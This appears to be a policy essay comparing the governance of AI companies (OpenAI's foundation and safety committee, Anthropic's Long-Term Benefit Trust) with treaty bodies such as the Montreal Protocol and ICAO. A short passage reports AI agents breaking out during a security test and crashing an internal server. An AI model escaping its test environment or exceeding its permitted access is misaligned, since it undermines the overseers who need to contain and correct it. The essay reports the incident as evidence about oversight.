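OpenAI's directors had far more power than Meta's Board. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and when it created a business in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept full control of that business. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but could not elect any directors. The directors chose their own successors, and their legal duty was to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, not to investors.

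On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. No investor or employee had the right to overrule the decision. But within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Four days after dismissing him the board took him back, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

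The OpenAI episode is weaker evidence about safety oversight than people often assume, because a later outside review found that the board had acted over a breakdown in trust, not concerns about the safety of the company's products. The directors also gave staff almost no details, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they could not check. A board that publicly gave a clear safety reason for its decision might have kept the support of more staff.

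### What OpenAI's foundation can do now

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, have legal authority over charities. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge.

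In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

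The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the information directors regularly get. The company must also give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs. Only the foundation can give up its control, and it must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change that would remove its right to appoint directors.

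Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, called the result a substantial improvement but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). One difficulty is that the foundation's wealth is largely its stake in the company, now worth nearly $200 billion. Another is that most of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

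The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally asked the company to delay two models, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this but noted that the public did not know when or why the delays happened.

The Hugging Face incident followed earlier warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious behaviour by AI agents to a security test but advised that the test did not need to stop. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched the server and resumed such tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these warnings. The committee's members work part-time, and the paper found no public evidence that the foundation had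 any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The agents broke out during testing, before any release, so a committee that can halt a release may still fail to prevent this kind of accident.

The OpenAI Foundation has since strengthened the committee. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as a director who observes the company's board without a vote, according to its announcement. His appointment appears to satisfy Delaware's condition that, within a year, at least two foundation directors not serve on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also urged outsiders to judge developers by verifiable behaviour.

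Later that month OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This shows the company will sometimes hold a product back, but not that the committee made it do so. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a designated substitute decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though the committee can intervene.

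A committee of part-time directors also needs employees who are willing to bring it bad news. In October Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak up. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said they had acted within the company's working norms at the time and denied being the source of a leak to the press. This is one side of an employment dispute, but if they are right about the effect on colleagues, the committee has lost some of its best sources, even if the dismissals were justified.

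### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Like its rival OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but in 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust that would gradually gain the right to choose most of its directors. The Trust holds a special class of shares that originally let it elect one of five directors, rising to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The board later grew to seven members, and the Trust can appoint and remove four of them. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees first made up a majority of the board in 2026.

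Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* provides for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees now elect their successors for one-year terms. Recent additions include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July, and Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026). The Trust's shares carry no right to profits, so Anthropic presumably pays its running costs.

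Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, which gave it many new owners with an interest in profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, leaves the Trust's board majority in place. It also gives the seven founders, through a jointly owned company, 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Outside shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders, which protects the company from investors but leaves the Trust facing a single powerful bloc.

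The Trust has only indirect power over any particular decision. If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they would have no right to order a halt. They would have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or replace them, and those directors would then have to stop the release or dismiss the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to leave such a decision to the board.

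Even a vacancy can weaken the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October one of the four board seats the Trust fills was empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the Trust's directors no longer had a majority, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie between the two groups.

The founders may also be able to override the Trust. Under the original terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not tell how easily shareholders could do this. The trust agreement was still not public in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust,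 and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* likewise describes the structure as a plan for long after Anthropic's leaders depart.

The Trust has appointed directors, but it is not publicly known to have removed one or forced Anthropic to drop a plan. This could be because management takes the trustees' views into account beforehand, or because the trustees have never seriously disagreed with management. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its members may still be well suited to judging whether executives are honest, which was the issue at OpenAI in 2023.

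### Why legal control can fail

OpenAI's directors controlled the company, but most of its value depended on employees who could leave. If the directors had refused to take Altman back, they would have kept the name and the offices, while hundreds of those employees built similar systems at Microsoft, which also had rights to much of OpenAI's existing technology. The board would then have had no say over the work it was supposed to supervise. North Korea similarly escaped its inspectors by leaving the treaty that gave them their authority.

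Investors can also leave or refuse to put in more money, which matters more as companies take on larger commitments. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue. Anthropic could afford a halt of a few weeks, but a year-long halt might leave it unable to pay its bills, and the trustees would know this when deciding whether to press for one.

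Customers make the problem worse because they can switch to a competitor whose board has not objected. A cautious board may then hurt its own company without making the world much safer, since the competitor may release something just as dangerous. Anthropic's filing suggests that its management sees things this way. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company would accept outside evaluators even if its competitors did not, but would slow its development only if the whole industry slowed too.

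Employees' threats to resign can also strengthen a board. Google's employees brought down its council in 2019, but they objected to one of its members, not to oversight. OpenAI's employees saved Altman's job in 2023, yet by October 2026, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If hundreds of engineers would resign unless the company obeyed its safety committee, the committee would be much stronger than its legal powers suggest. This is partly why the dismissals of safety staff matter.

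Whether a company obeys its board also depends largely on how much it would lose by complying. Meta loses almost nothing by restoring or deleting one post, and would look bad if it defied a ruling it had promised to follow. A company also loses relatively little by briefly delaying a new model. None of these companies' boards has yet imposed a long halt on an important product against management's wishes, so nobody knows whether one could.

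State officials were in a better position because OpenAI could not simply replace them or stop paying them. They did not need the staff's goodwill, and they stopped the plan to end the nonprofit's oversight. But companies can threaten to move. OpenAI's first promise in California's memorandum is to keep its headquarters in the state, and the foundation must give notice before agreeing to a move.

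### The case for keeping such boards

Critics argue that company boards let firms look responsible while doing what they would have done anyway. A famous name on an ethics board is useful publicity, and a government may postpone regulation if a company seems to be regulating itself. Google's council fits this criticism, though it was too short-lived to prove it. Members of Axon's board resigned when the company ignored their advice, evidently because they were worried about lending it their names.

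Defenders can point to results that probably would not have happened without the boards. Meta publishes a reply to every recommendation from its board and now has to give reasons for decisions it once barely explained. OpenAI's safety committee requested two formal delays, which the public learned of only because the committee's chair later testified under oath. Axon's armed drone might have gone ahead if nine respected members of its ethics board had not resigned together.

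A delay of a few weeks is most useful when engineers use it to fix a fault or finish a test, and Kolter's account suggests that the committee's questions gave them time to do so. The benefit would be easier to judge if OpenAI disclosed which models the committee delayed and what changed before their release. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to include this information in the report on its mission that it must publish at least once a year. Outside auditors, whom leading developers promised to hire under a White House accord in 2026, might also uncover some of it.

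A company board also has an advantage over the international bodies because it already has access to the company it oversees. The IAEA lost access to Iran's bombed sites, and the OPCW could not find Syria's hidden weapons until the government fell. Kolter can attend OpenAI's board meetings and ask for data before a model comes out. This access is useful even if the committee would lose an open dispute with management, provided it hears about problems in time and can tell someone with more power.

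## Ozone protection and civil aviation, where international bodies worked

The international bodies that protect the ozone layer and keep airliners safe have a much better record than those described so far, though they have little more power to punish. Countries follow their rules largely because those that don't can lose trade or air routes.

### The working parts of the Montreal Protocol

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift upwards and destroy this ozone. British scientists reported in 1985 that ozone over Antarctica was thinning badly every spring. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to halve their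 use of CFCs by 1998. Scientists soon realised that halving CFC use would not save the ozone layer, so the treaty's success depended on whether members could tighten the limits.

The evidence for doing so comes from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. Members must review the limits at least every four years with the panels' help. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the US ocean and atmosphere agency, lists British, American and Rwandan co-chairs for the latest scientific review, which is due in full at the end of 2026.

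The technology panel is more unusual, because many of the engineers on its committees work for companies that make or use the chemicals. They know which substitutes work, but they also have a stake in the answer. Competition limits the effect of this bias, because an engineer who insists that nobody can build a refrigerator without CFCs loses credibility if a rival is about to sell one.

Members can then tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires them to try to reach consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, and the decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, without new ratification. Members adopted the first such adjustment in London on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's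 *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Adding new chemicals is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The amendment from the same meeting took effect in August 1992.

The original rule also required the majority to represent at least half of members' consumption of the chemicals, which favoured rich countries. An amendment text from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's small permanent staff, replaced that requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so neither group can outvote the other. This addresses the Soviet Union's objection to the Baruch Plan, that one bloc would always win. In practice, members have agreed on every adjustment by consensus, but a country that holds out knows the others could proceed without it.

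Trade restrictions give countries a reason to join the treaty. Members may not buy the controlled chemicals from non-members or sell these chemicals to them, and the import ban extends to listed products such as refrigerators containing CFCs. A non-member can avoid these restrictions by proving that it keeps to the treaty's limits. A country that left the treaty would face the same restrictions, whereas North Korea faced no automatic penalty for leaving the NPT.

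The restrictions become more powerful as more countries join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving up CFCs would cost a country 8 and that its trade in the affected goods is worth 20. If *m* is the share of the world market inside the treaty, staying out costs the country 20*m*. It gains by joining if

*20m > 8*, or *m > 40%*.

If members make up only a tenth of the market, an outsider loses 2 from the restrictions and stays out. The drafters avoided this weak start by having the treaty take effect only once at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had joined. At that share, an outsider loses about 13. South Korea, a growing exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992 partly to avoid the restrictions, and by 2009 every UN member had joined.

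Poorer countries had contributed little to the problem, and China and India refused to join without financial help. Members therefore gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and in 1990 created a Multilateral Fund, to which richer countries contribute. The fund pays the "incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra expense of converting a refrigerator factory to a different gas. Rich and poor countries have equal weight on its executive committee. If a developing country reports that it cannot comply because the money has not arrived, members must consider the problem before starting compliance proceedings against it.

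The 1987 treaty left members to decide later how to respond to violations. They then set up an Implementation Committee of ten countries, half of them developing. Countries can report themselves to the committee, which usually starts by agreeing on a plan with the country and finding it technical or financial help. The next step is a warning. As a last step, members can suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals it controls.

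Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it admitted that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. Despite Russia's objection, members approved a plan that offered international aid but restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000, with foreign donors paying much of the cost.

### What the treaty has achieved

Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering more slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades, and the weather hides the recovery in any single year. The WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reported that the 2025 ozone hole was one of the weakest in over two decades. A year later, an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of measurements. Scientists quoted by NOAA (2026) estimated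 that this hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air still held as much of these chemicals as it did in 2000. They still expect the layer to recover later this century.

The treaty does not count chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that little escapes. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that more is leaking than experts expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

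The Multilateral Fund is also shrinking. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Almost half of the new total is unspent money from earlier years. The members' technology panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agreed sum is about 41% to 57% of that estimate, though the Secretariat calls it adequate.

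### The banned gas that came back

Members report their own production, and the treaty has no inspectors to check the figures. Measurements of the air revealed the most serious known violation.

If scientists know how much of a gas the atmosphere holds and how quickly sunlight destroys it, they can work out how much people are releasing:

*emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total*

CFC-11, for example, was used in making insulating foam and lasts about 52 years in the air on average. If the atmosphere holds 5.2 million tonnes, about 100,000 tonnes disappear each year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, then about 60,000 tonnes must have entered the air from old foam, leaks or new production.

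Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2010. In May 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that the gas's concentration in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected, and that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. Emissions from old foam were unlikely to explain the increase. Investigators from a campaign group then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the gas because it was cheaper.

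A year later, a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol traced the source using measurements from South Korea and Japan. The team worked out where the air had come from when readings jumped, and attributed about 7,000 tonnes of the increase in annual emissions to eastern China, mainly two industrial provinces. That was at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries where no station was close enough to detect it.

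China's government sent inspectors to foam factories and shut down illegal producers. By 2019 annual global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes below their recent average, and emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their level before the rise. Members discussed the problem at their meetings but never brought a formal case against China.

Taking the measurements did not require China's permission, so China could not deny access as Iran and Syria did. The attribution came from scientists who published their methods, so it was hard to dismiss as a rival's accusation. It also helped that the Chinese government had little to gain from the illegal production, which mostly benefited small firms. A government that had ordered the production might have reacted differently.

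This kind of detection depends on stations in the right places. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are losing the ability to track long-term recovery. In November 2026 members could not agree on arrangements for new stations, mostly in the global South, or on measures against illegal trade. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is more plentiful in the air than countries' reports account for. Members asked for more research and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, a weaker response than China's crackdown on CFC-11.

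### How aviation standards gain force

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal, similarly separates finding a problem from acting on it. Ho and colleagues list it among the precedents for an AI standards body. Governments agreed to create it in a 1944 treaty, the Chicago Convention, and it now has 193 members. Its standards cover matters such as pilots' licences, air traffic control and flight recorders.

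Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection that includes a history of ICAO by Heffernan and Schwartz, describes how ICAO adopts a standard. Technical experts draft it, a commission of 19 specialists reviews it, and two-thirds of the 36-member Council must approve it. It then takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's member countries disapprove. Blocking a standard therefore takes 97 countries, whereas any one of the 128 countries in the talks on autonomous weapons can block a text. A country that cannot or will not apply an ICAO standard may file a "difference", which lets it opt out without stopping the others.

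ICAO also audits countries, though not individual airlines or airports. Its auditors check whether a government has proper safety laws and staff to enforce them, and ICAO publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft or fine a government. Other countries impose the penalty, because they can refuse foreign airlines permission to land.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators, placing countries that meet ICAO standards in Category 1 and those that don't in Category 2. In May 2021 it moved Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights as their own. The FAA gave Mexico technical help and restored its rating in September 2023. The EU instead publishes a list of unsafe airlines and bans them from its airports. In 2007 it banned every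 Indonesian airline, and it lifted the last of those bans only in 2018.

ICAO's findings can lead to such penalties. In early 2015, its auditors found that Thailand's regulator had not checked airlines properly before certifying them. Within weeks, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO put a public warning beside Thailand's name in June, and the FAA downgraded the country in December. Thailand, which depends heavily on tourism, replaced its regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO removed its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until 2025.

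The FAA began its ratings in 1992, after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. ICAO did not make its own audits compulsory until 1999. So the aviation system started with the United States, a large market, acting alone, rather than with an impartial body that later acquired some force. The international audits then gave other countries a common basis for their decisions.

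This arrangement leaves much of the power with governments that are not impartial. A small country could put little pressure on the United States by closing its airports to American airlines. But American regulators can lose authority when they make mistakes. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, China and the EU grounded the aircraft in March 2019 before the FAA, which had certified it, did the same.

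Flying has become much safer under this system. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a colleague calculated that about one passenger died per 13.7 million boardings from 2018 to 2022, compared with one per 350,000 from 1968 to 1977. Better engines, instruments and training explain much of the improvement. ICAO helped to spread some of these, but nobody can say how much of the improvement it produced.

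### When aviation's members are in conflict

On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Russia denied responsibility, and a year later it vetoed a UN Security Council proposal for an international court to try those responsible.

The Chicago Convention forbids countries to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia to ICAO's Council over the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which killed many of their citizens. Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken its obligations, the first time it had decided the substance of a dispute between members. Russia rejected the finding and appealed to the International Court of Justice that September.

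Like the OPCW over Syria, the Council reached a judgment despite a great power's opposition. But it ruled more than ten years after the attack, and the judges were governments. Most disputes never reach a ruling, because countries settle them or use procedures in their own air agreements. If a country defies a ruling, ICAO can suspend its vote, and other members can close their airspace to its airlines.

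The second threat, losing routes, works on a government that still has routes and hopes to keep them, so by 2025 it meant little to Russia. The United States, the EU and others had closed their airspace to Russian airlines after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia had also kept hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft and put many of them on its own register while they were still registered abroad, which led ICAO to issue a safety warning. Russian airlines could still fly at home and to friendly countries.

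### Whether these were easy cases

Sceptics object that these problems would have been easy to solve under almost any institutional design. Substitutes for CFCs were available, a few firms made most of the chemicals, and every government wants its citizens to fly safely.

The dates give only partial support to the claim about substitutes:

| Date | Decision | State of the substitutes |
|---|---|---|
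| 1978 | The United States bans most CFCs in spray cans | Other propellants are cheap and already on sale |
| September 1987 | Richer countries agree to halve CFC use by 1998 | No ozone-safe replacement for CFCs in refrigerators or car air conditioners is in commercial production |
| 1988 | | An American firm offers a citrus-based solvent for cleaning electronics; DuPont, the largest CFC maker, promises to stop making CFCs |
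| June 1990 | Richer countries agree to end CFC use by 2000 | The first commercial plant for the main replacement refrigerant opens later that year |
| November 1992 | They bring the deadline forward to 1996 | Manufacturers are switching to the new refrigerants |

Governments agreed on the first cut before industry could replace CFCs in some of their most important uses. The cut gave companies a reason to develop substitutes by guaranteeing a market for them. As substitutes appeared, members could tighten the limits quickly without negotiating a new treaty. The treaty also allowed exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers, so the uses where CFCs were hardest to replace did not delay cuts in the others.

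But the negotiators of 1987 had reason to expect CFC substitutes. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation made them worth producing, and chemists already knew the likely candidates. If nobody had been able to make a safe refrigerant, the voting rule would not have solved the problem, and members would probably have relaxed the limits or granted large exemptions.

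That happened to some extent with methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone. The same treaty, panels and voting rule applied, but the phase-out was harder and slower because strawberry and tomato growers had political influence and no equally good replacement. Richer countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions that year for more than a third of its 1991 consumption, and some growers kept theirs until 2016.

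The strongest point for the sceptics is how much the United States gained from acting. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs in line with the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country took part. Most of the benefit came from fewer skin cancer deaths over many decades. Estimates over such a period are rough, but the benefits would have to be overstated by a factor of more than 60 to fall below the costs. The United States could therefore act first and press others to follow, without facing the dilemma of 1946, when going first could have been disastrous.

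The small number of producers also helped. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and large chemical companies could expect to sell the replacements. The illegal CFC-11 came from an industry of many small foam makers, who saved money by cheating and had no patents on replacements.

A later decision helps to show how much of the Montreal Protocol's success came from its design and how much from the nature of the ozone problem. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a climate treaty, already covered HFC emissions from richer countries, yet by 2016 world consumption of HFCs was growing by 10% to 15% a year. That year the members of the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali and agreed to cut HFC consumption. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to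 the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all members met their first targets. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of the 198 members had ratified the amendment by November 2026.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with the same gases differently. It limited what factories made and sold, included developing countries and paid for their conversion. This suggests that the treaty's design itself made some difference. The comparison is imperfect, because by 2016 better substitutes had appeared and the EU had passed its own limits. The Secretariat says the approach suited HFCs because substitutes existed for many, though not all, uses.

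Countries shared an interest in aviation safety, but that did not guarantee compliance. Thailand and Mexico had as much reason as anyone to avoid crashes, yet both let their oversight fall below the standard until other countries restricted their airlines. A government saves money immediately by employing too few inspectors, while an accident may never come. Audits and ratings meant that weak oversight could lead to restrictions before an accident happened.

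ICAO's work on carbon emissions shows how much the shared interest matters. Its members agreed on a scheme under which airlines pay to offset some of their emissions, but only after the EU had tried to impose its own system on foreign airlines. China and Russia stayed out of the voluntary phase, which runs through 2026, and argued that the targets were unfair to developing countries. ICAO used the same Council and kind of standards as it does for safety, but a country's emissions do not make its flights more dangerous, and no government has closed its airports to another country's airlines for staying out of the scheme.

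## What separates the bodies that failed from those that worked

Ozone protection and civil aviation did better than the other cases and differ from them in several ways, but only some of those differences help explain why.

| Body | Task | Voting rule | Access to evidence | Source of money | Who could leave, and the cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | Own and license | Majority, no veto on penalties | Its own mines and plants | Never settled | A host could seize plants; others would have about a year's warning | Never created |
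| IAEA | Verify and judge | Majority, but a veto at the Security Council | Needs the host's consent | Members' dues | NPT members, on three months' notice; no automatic penalty | Good detection, weak enforcement |
| OPCW | Verify; attribute attacks in Syria | Two-thirds if consensus fails | Needs the host's consent | Members' dues | Any member; some loss of chemical trade | Declared weapons destroyed, hidden ones missed |
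| Biological Weapons Convention | Collect members' forms | Consensus | Members' own reports | Members' dues | Any member; no penalty | No inspectors; Soviet programme undetected for years |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Write rules | Consensus | Little needed | Members' dues | Any member, but a veto makes leaving unnecessary | Blocked |
| IPCC | Assess evidence | Consensus | Published research | Voluntary contributions | Any government; no penalty | Influential reports, blocked timetable |
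| UN AI panel | Assess evidence | Experts decide | Research and developers' data | UN staff, donors | Governments can ignore it | Too early to judge |
| Company boards | Advise, judge or halt | Members' votes | What the company supplies | The company | Owners can close some boards; staff can resign | Obeyed on small matters |
| Montreal Protocol | Write rules, review compliance | Two-thirds if consensus fails | Open air and members' reports | Members' contributions | Any member; loss of trade | 99.5% of the substances phased out |
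| ICAO | Write rules, audit | Two-thirds of the Council | Audits, and aircraft that land abroad | Members' dues | Any member; loss of air routes | Much safer flying |

The clearest difference is how much members lose by leaving or failing to comply. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would lose trade in the chemicals it controls, and one that lets its aviation oversight slip can lose air routes, as Thailand and Mexico found. North Korea faced no automatic penalty for leaving the NPT, and OpenAI's employees could leave for jobs at Microsoft. The OPCW falls in between. Its treaty bars members from trading certain chemicals with non-members, which gives countries with a chemical industry a reason to join, but Assad's government lost little more than its vote when it was suspended.

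Evidence is also easier to get in the two successful cases, because collecting it doesn't require the suspect's permission. Scientists used measurements taken in South Korea and Japan to detect illegal CFC-11 emissions elsewhere. Aircraft from a country with lax regulators still have to land at foreign airports, where officials can inspect them. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can learn something from satellites, but for most of their work they need a government to let them in.

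Majority voting does not separate the successes from the failures, since the IAEA and the OPCW have it too. It let both reach verdicts that a veto would have blocked, yet Iran still kept inspectors out and Assad still hid bombs. The source of funding explains even less, since governments' contributions pay for the two successes and for most of the other bodies. A modest task does not ensure success either. The IPCC only assesses research and has gone three years without a timetable, while ICAO writes rules for the world's airlines.

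Ten cases are too few to settle the matter. A feature shared by exactly two of the ten bodies has a 1 in 45 chance of matching the two successes by luck. Checking 20 unrelated features of this kind would give about a 36% chance of at least one match. Larger studies can test whether how much members lose by leaving or breaking rules matters more generally.

### What evaluations of treaties found

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a 2022 review by Poirier, Hoffman and their colleagues. According to Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. It then combined the results of the 82 better ones.

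Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable benefit on average. A few seemed to do harm. Child labour rose among countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and fell among those that joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which does not concern children. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

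The team compared four features that negotiators can choose in treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. This agrees with the table and is discouraging for inspectorates, which mostly offer oversight and transparency. Treaties from larger negotiating forums also tended to achieve less, though the evidence is only suggestive. Poirier and Hoffman think drafters may weaken a text to satisfy more countries, as happened in the talks on autonomous weapons.

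The team had listed enforcement as a comparison to make before seeing the results, in its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. But the method has weaknesses. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. A large study of a small effect can therefore score higher than a small study of a large effect. "No measurable effect" also covers treaties that nobody has studied well.

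The Montreal Protocol is an exception to the review's finding that environmental treaties did poorly on average. It restricts trade and lets members suspend a violator's rights, which makes it a good example of the finding about enforcement.

### Which organisations survive

Survival is easier to measure than success. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ended, at an average age of 23 years. That average leaves out the survivors, so it understates how long a new organisation is likely to last. Security organisations were more likely than average to end, and technical and scientific ones were less likely.

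Many of the 218 organisations counted as dead had been reorganised. Successors replaced 61, and another 40 merged with or joined an existing body. Governments dissolved 58 outright and let 48 fade away. Those last two groups make up about 19% of all the organisations in the study, half the headline death rate.

An organisation can also survive without achieving anything. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations that promote free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. Gray counted an organisation as dead in any year in which a standard yearbook left it out or listed it as inactive. For the rest, Gray compared the members' trade with a prediction based on the size of their economies, the distance between them, and any shared border, language or colonial past:

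*gap = actual trade − predicted trade*

An organisation counted as a "zombie" if it kept meeting while its members traded less than their circumstances would suggest. About 52% of the organisations in the sample were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. The autonomous weapons talks would probably count as a zombie on a similar test, since delegates meet every year but last adopted a protocol in 2003.

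The test can be unfair. Gray acknowledges that the Economic Community of West African States did little for trade but became an effective peacekeeper. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray instead compares an organisation's meetings and activity with its past record.

Gray's explanation is that living organisations attract good staff and let them make decisions. The Caribbean trade bloc CARICOM put its headquarters in Guyana when that country was fairly prosperous. Guyana later became poor and its capital dangerous, and a review CARICOM commissioned found that it struggled to fill senior posts. The founders had not meant to weaken CARICOM, so its decline cannot simply reflect their intentions.

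Organisations with more staff are also more likely to survive. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, followed a sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. Over that period, 36 died, 16 gave way to a successor and 9 became part of another body. Only four organisations with more than 50 staff died, including the League of Nations. In the models that include all the main factors, a large secretariat cuts the risk of death in any given year by roughly 77% to 90%. Clauses that let members amend or leave a treaty made no difference. Organisations with majority voting were more likely to die in their first ten years or so, and less likely after that.

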